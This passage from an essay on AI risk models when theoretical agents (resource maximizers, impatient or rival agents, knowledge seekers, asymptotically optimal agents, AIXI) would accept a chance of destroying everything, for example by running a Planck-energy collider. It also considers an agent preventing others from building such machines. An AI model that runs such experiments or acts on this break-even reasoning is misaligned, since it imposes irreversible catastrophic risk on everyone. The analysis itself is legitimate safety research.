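An agent can also study physics to avoid an accident. A reader of Yudkowsky's post estimated that all future science might be worth a 10% chance of destroying the world. The reader assigned a tenth of that value to physics, and a hundredth of physics' share to the Large Hadron Collider, which gave an acceptable risk of 1 in 10,000. Another reader objected that an experiment's value isn't proportional to how much knowledge it provides, because the most valuable knowledge at present is whatever helps people avoid extinction.

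The same distinction matters to a resource maximizer. Suppose it could run a safe test that would show for certain whether the collider in the first row of the break-even table was fatal. If it thought the risk was 0.1%, it would run the collider even without the test, and the test would be worth about 0.1% of R. If it thought the risk was 1%, it would refuse to run the collider without the test, and the test would be worth about 0.4% of R because it would probably make the discovery available. In either case, the AI should be willing to use at least as many resources on the test as on the collider.

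Several such tests are possible. In the survey, ten people thought that better theories beyond the Standard Model would help settle whether the vacuum is metastable, and four suggested more precise measurements of the Higgs boson. The most common suggestion for finding out whether technology could trigger decay was to study small-scale transitions in materials such as liquid helium. *Destroying the universe* adds that theorists should be able to settle whether small black holes trigger decay. Astronomers could rule this out by finding a natural black hole that is evaporating, because if such black holes could trigger decay, they would already have destroyed the universe.

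The largest uncertainty in the Standard Model's prediction comes from the mass of the top quark, which an electron-positron collider could measure more cleanly than the Large Hadron Collider can. The first stage of the Future Circular Collider could produce pairs of top quarks, although its collisions would be far less energetic than those physicists already produce. The defensive motive can therefore justify building a new collider without justifying higher-energy collisions.

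Knowing about the danger would mainly help the agent decide which experiments to avoid, how widely to spread, and whether it needed to prevent anyone else from building a particular machine. It wouldn't let the agent stop a bubble that had already formed, because the bubble's wall would arrive almost as soon as the light that showed it was coming.

Cautious agents can also have reason to take risks if doing so might protect them from other threats. Jones finds that people with bounded utility accept a much higher risk of extinction if AI also reduces mortality, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption. Suppose an agent faces a 10% chance of losing everything to some other threat, and a collider has a 1% chance of revealing how to remove that threat. If the collider uses 0.1% of R and offers no other benefit, a linear agent would accept about a 1 in 9,000 risk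 of the collider destroying everything. The agent that is 99% of the way to its goal would accept about 1 in 900, because it values the resources the collider uses much less but values its survival just as much.

### Agents that won't wait

An impatient agent values resources less the later it gets them. Suppose the same experiment has an expected gain of 0.5% and a 1-in-1,000 risk. If the agent's valuation fell by 1% for each year of delay, it would wait at most about 22 years for research that removed the risk, compared with a billion years for the patient agent. If its valuation fell by 10% a year, it would wait about two years.

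Impatience also makes an agent less interested in the largest experiments, as Bostrom notes of new technology in general. If an agent discounts the future at 1% a year, a benefit that arrives in 1,000 years is worth about a 20,000th of the same benefit today, and a Planck-energy collider would take far longer than that to build and run. An impatient agent is therefore most dangerous if it can run a risky experiment quickly and use the result at once.

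Rivals can make even a patient agent hurry. Suppose a certain collision is either harmless or always fatal, and there is a probability *w* that a rival will run it whatever the agent does. Refusing to run the experiment then protects the agent only if the rival refuses too. If G is the experiment's expected gain after costs, the agent should run it when

(1 − r)(1 + G) > 1 − wr,

which makes the break-even risk

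r* = G / (1 + G − w).

With the usual gain of about 0.4%, an agent without rivals accepts a 0.4% risk. If it has a rival that is 90% likely to run the experiment, the risk it accepts rises to 3.8%, and if the rival is 99% likely to, it rises to about 29%. An agent certain that its rival would go ahead would accept any risk. An agent with a rival would also accept more risk if the first to make the discovery could use it to defeat the other.

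The argument is weaker if each collision has its own random chance of causing vacuum decay. The agent's experiment then adds to the danger even if the rival runs one too, and the break-even risk returns to 0.4%. The agent might also prefer to stop the rival from building the machine.

*How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe*, in Scientific American, proposes a "Planck Collider Treaty" between civilizations, modelled on the 1963 treaty that restricted nuclear tests. In the formula, an effective treaty would lower *w*. The article argues that in the long term such a treaty is needed only within our local group of galaxies, because the expansion of the universe will isolate the rest. But this will take about 150 billion years, and until then more distant rivals also matter. Ord calculates that an event happening now in any galaxy within 16.5 billion light years could eventually affect us.

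Stone is more pessimistic in the post *interstellar travel will probably doom the long term future*. He argues that once a civilization has spread to many star systems, perhaps hundreds of thousands of independent groups could cause a galaxy-scale disaster, so one of them almost certainly will unless an extremely effective government prevents it. If each of 100,000 groups had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of triggering vacuum decay, the chance that none would trigger it is about 1 in 22,000. The argument is persuasive only if decay can be triggered, and 11 of the 20 physicists in his survey rejected that possibility outright.

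A singleton could create the same problem by expanding. Ord warns that the values of distant settlements might drift away from their founders' aims. Copies of an AI in other galaxies could also reach different estimates of the same danger, and the most optimistic copy could destroy the others by running the experiment. To prevent this, the agent would have to build its limits on experiments into every probe before launch.

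### Agents that want knowledge for its own sake

Some theoretical agents, unlike a resource maximizer, value knowledge itself. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, define one whose only goal is to gather as much information about the world as possible. It begins with a probability for each possible environment and updates these as it makes observations. Its reward for an observation is the information gain,

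Σ P_new(ν) × log [P_new(ν) / P_old(ν)],

where the sum runs over the possible environments ν. The gain is large if the observation changes the agent's beliefs a great deal and zero if it leaves them unchanged.

The measure has to be chosen carefully. An earlier agent sought out observations it couldn't predict, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that random noise distracts such an agent from telling environments apart. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau says that the agent might stare at an untuned television forever. The newer agent doesn't treat noise as information.

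Ordinary learning agents have to divide their time between exploring and using what they know. Orseau explains that a knowledge seeker doesn't face this trade-off because exploring is its goal. Such an agent would have reason to run a collider even if the results could never lead to useful technology.

However, Orseau and colleagues prove that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It gives no value to a trap where nothing ever changes, because its goal is to learn more. An agent whose only goal was to predict its observations perfectly might jump into such a trap.

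But the agent can accept a *chance* of destruction if it expects to learn enough. Suppose it could still learn K units of information safely, and a dangerous experiment would add *k* units if it survived. The break-even risk is

r* = k / (K + k).

If the agent can still learn 99 units safely and the experiment offers one more, it should accept a risk of up to 1% of destroying everything. It would do better to finish the safe research first, but as it does, it has less to lose and will accept more risk. With one safe unit left to learn, it would accept a risk of up to 50%, and with none left, any risk short of certainty.

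A knowledge seeker could well run an experiment that might destroy everything. If it starts with limited uncertainty about its environment, it has only a limited amount to learn, so it has less to lose as its ignorance shrinks. A resource maximizer, by contrast, has more to lose as its resources grow. An agent that wanted both would fall somewhere in between, depending on how many resources it would give up for a unit of knowledge.

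### Agents that must try everything

The result by Cohen and colleagues described earlier concerns a different kind of curiosity. Their agents want reward, and the guarantee that makes them explore is strong asymptotic optimality, which means that

V*(history) − V(history) → 0

with probability 1 as time passes. Here V is the future reward the agent can expect from its own behaviour, and V* is the most that any behaviour could achieve from the same position.

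The theorem depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the guarantee must hold in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including those with traps. The second, which Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption, is that the real environment does not offer near-maximal rewards forever.

Under these assumptions, any event the agent could cause will either happen or become inaccessible. Suppose some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent. The agent keeps trying that plan. Its chance of surviving *n* separate attempts is at most

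(1 − ε)ⁿ,

which approaches zero. The only alternative is for such opportunities to stop occurring. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would normally be able to destroy itself. If vacuum decay is impossible, the agent can't cause it, but the same argument applies to every other way of destroying itself.

The guarantee does not protect against destruction because it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its present position. A destroyed agent still satisfies it, because nothing it could do would improve its situation. Cohen and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for agents whose average performance approaches the best possible.

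One agent the theorem covers uses Thompson sampling. It picks a possible environment at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a certain collider is safe and provides enormous resources. About once every million draws, it will act as if this were certain and try to build the collider. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes another agent the theorem covers, Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, even if exploring lowers its reward.

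A researcher who helped prove the theorem wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to test such a possibility.

A Bayesian planner can permanently refuse to run an experiment it considers too dangerous. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones higher probabilities, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. According to Aslanides's *AIXIjs*, AIXI eventually learns how good its own behaviour is, but it may never learn that something else would have been better. It therefore isn't asymptotically optimal, so the theorem about asymptotically optimal agents doesn't apply to it.

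But AIXI's starting beliefs can lock it into a bad policy. An AIXI that began almost certain that every unfamiliar action was fatal would never test this, even if the experiments were safe and extremely valuable. If it began too confident that such actions were safe, it could destroy itself in its first experiment. Bayesian reasoning doesn't by itself make an agent cautious, since a Bayesian planner with linear utility would accept every risk in the linear column of the break-even table.

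Cohen and colleagues propose a safer design called Mentee, which explores only by letting a trusted mentor choose its actions. It is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot, and in the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor. But nobody has experience with Planck-energy collisions, so a mentor could keep the agent away from them only while it was exploring. The rest of the time, Mentee chooses whatever it expects to bring the most reward, which could still include running the collider.
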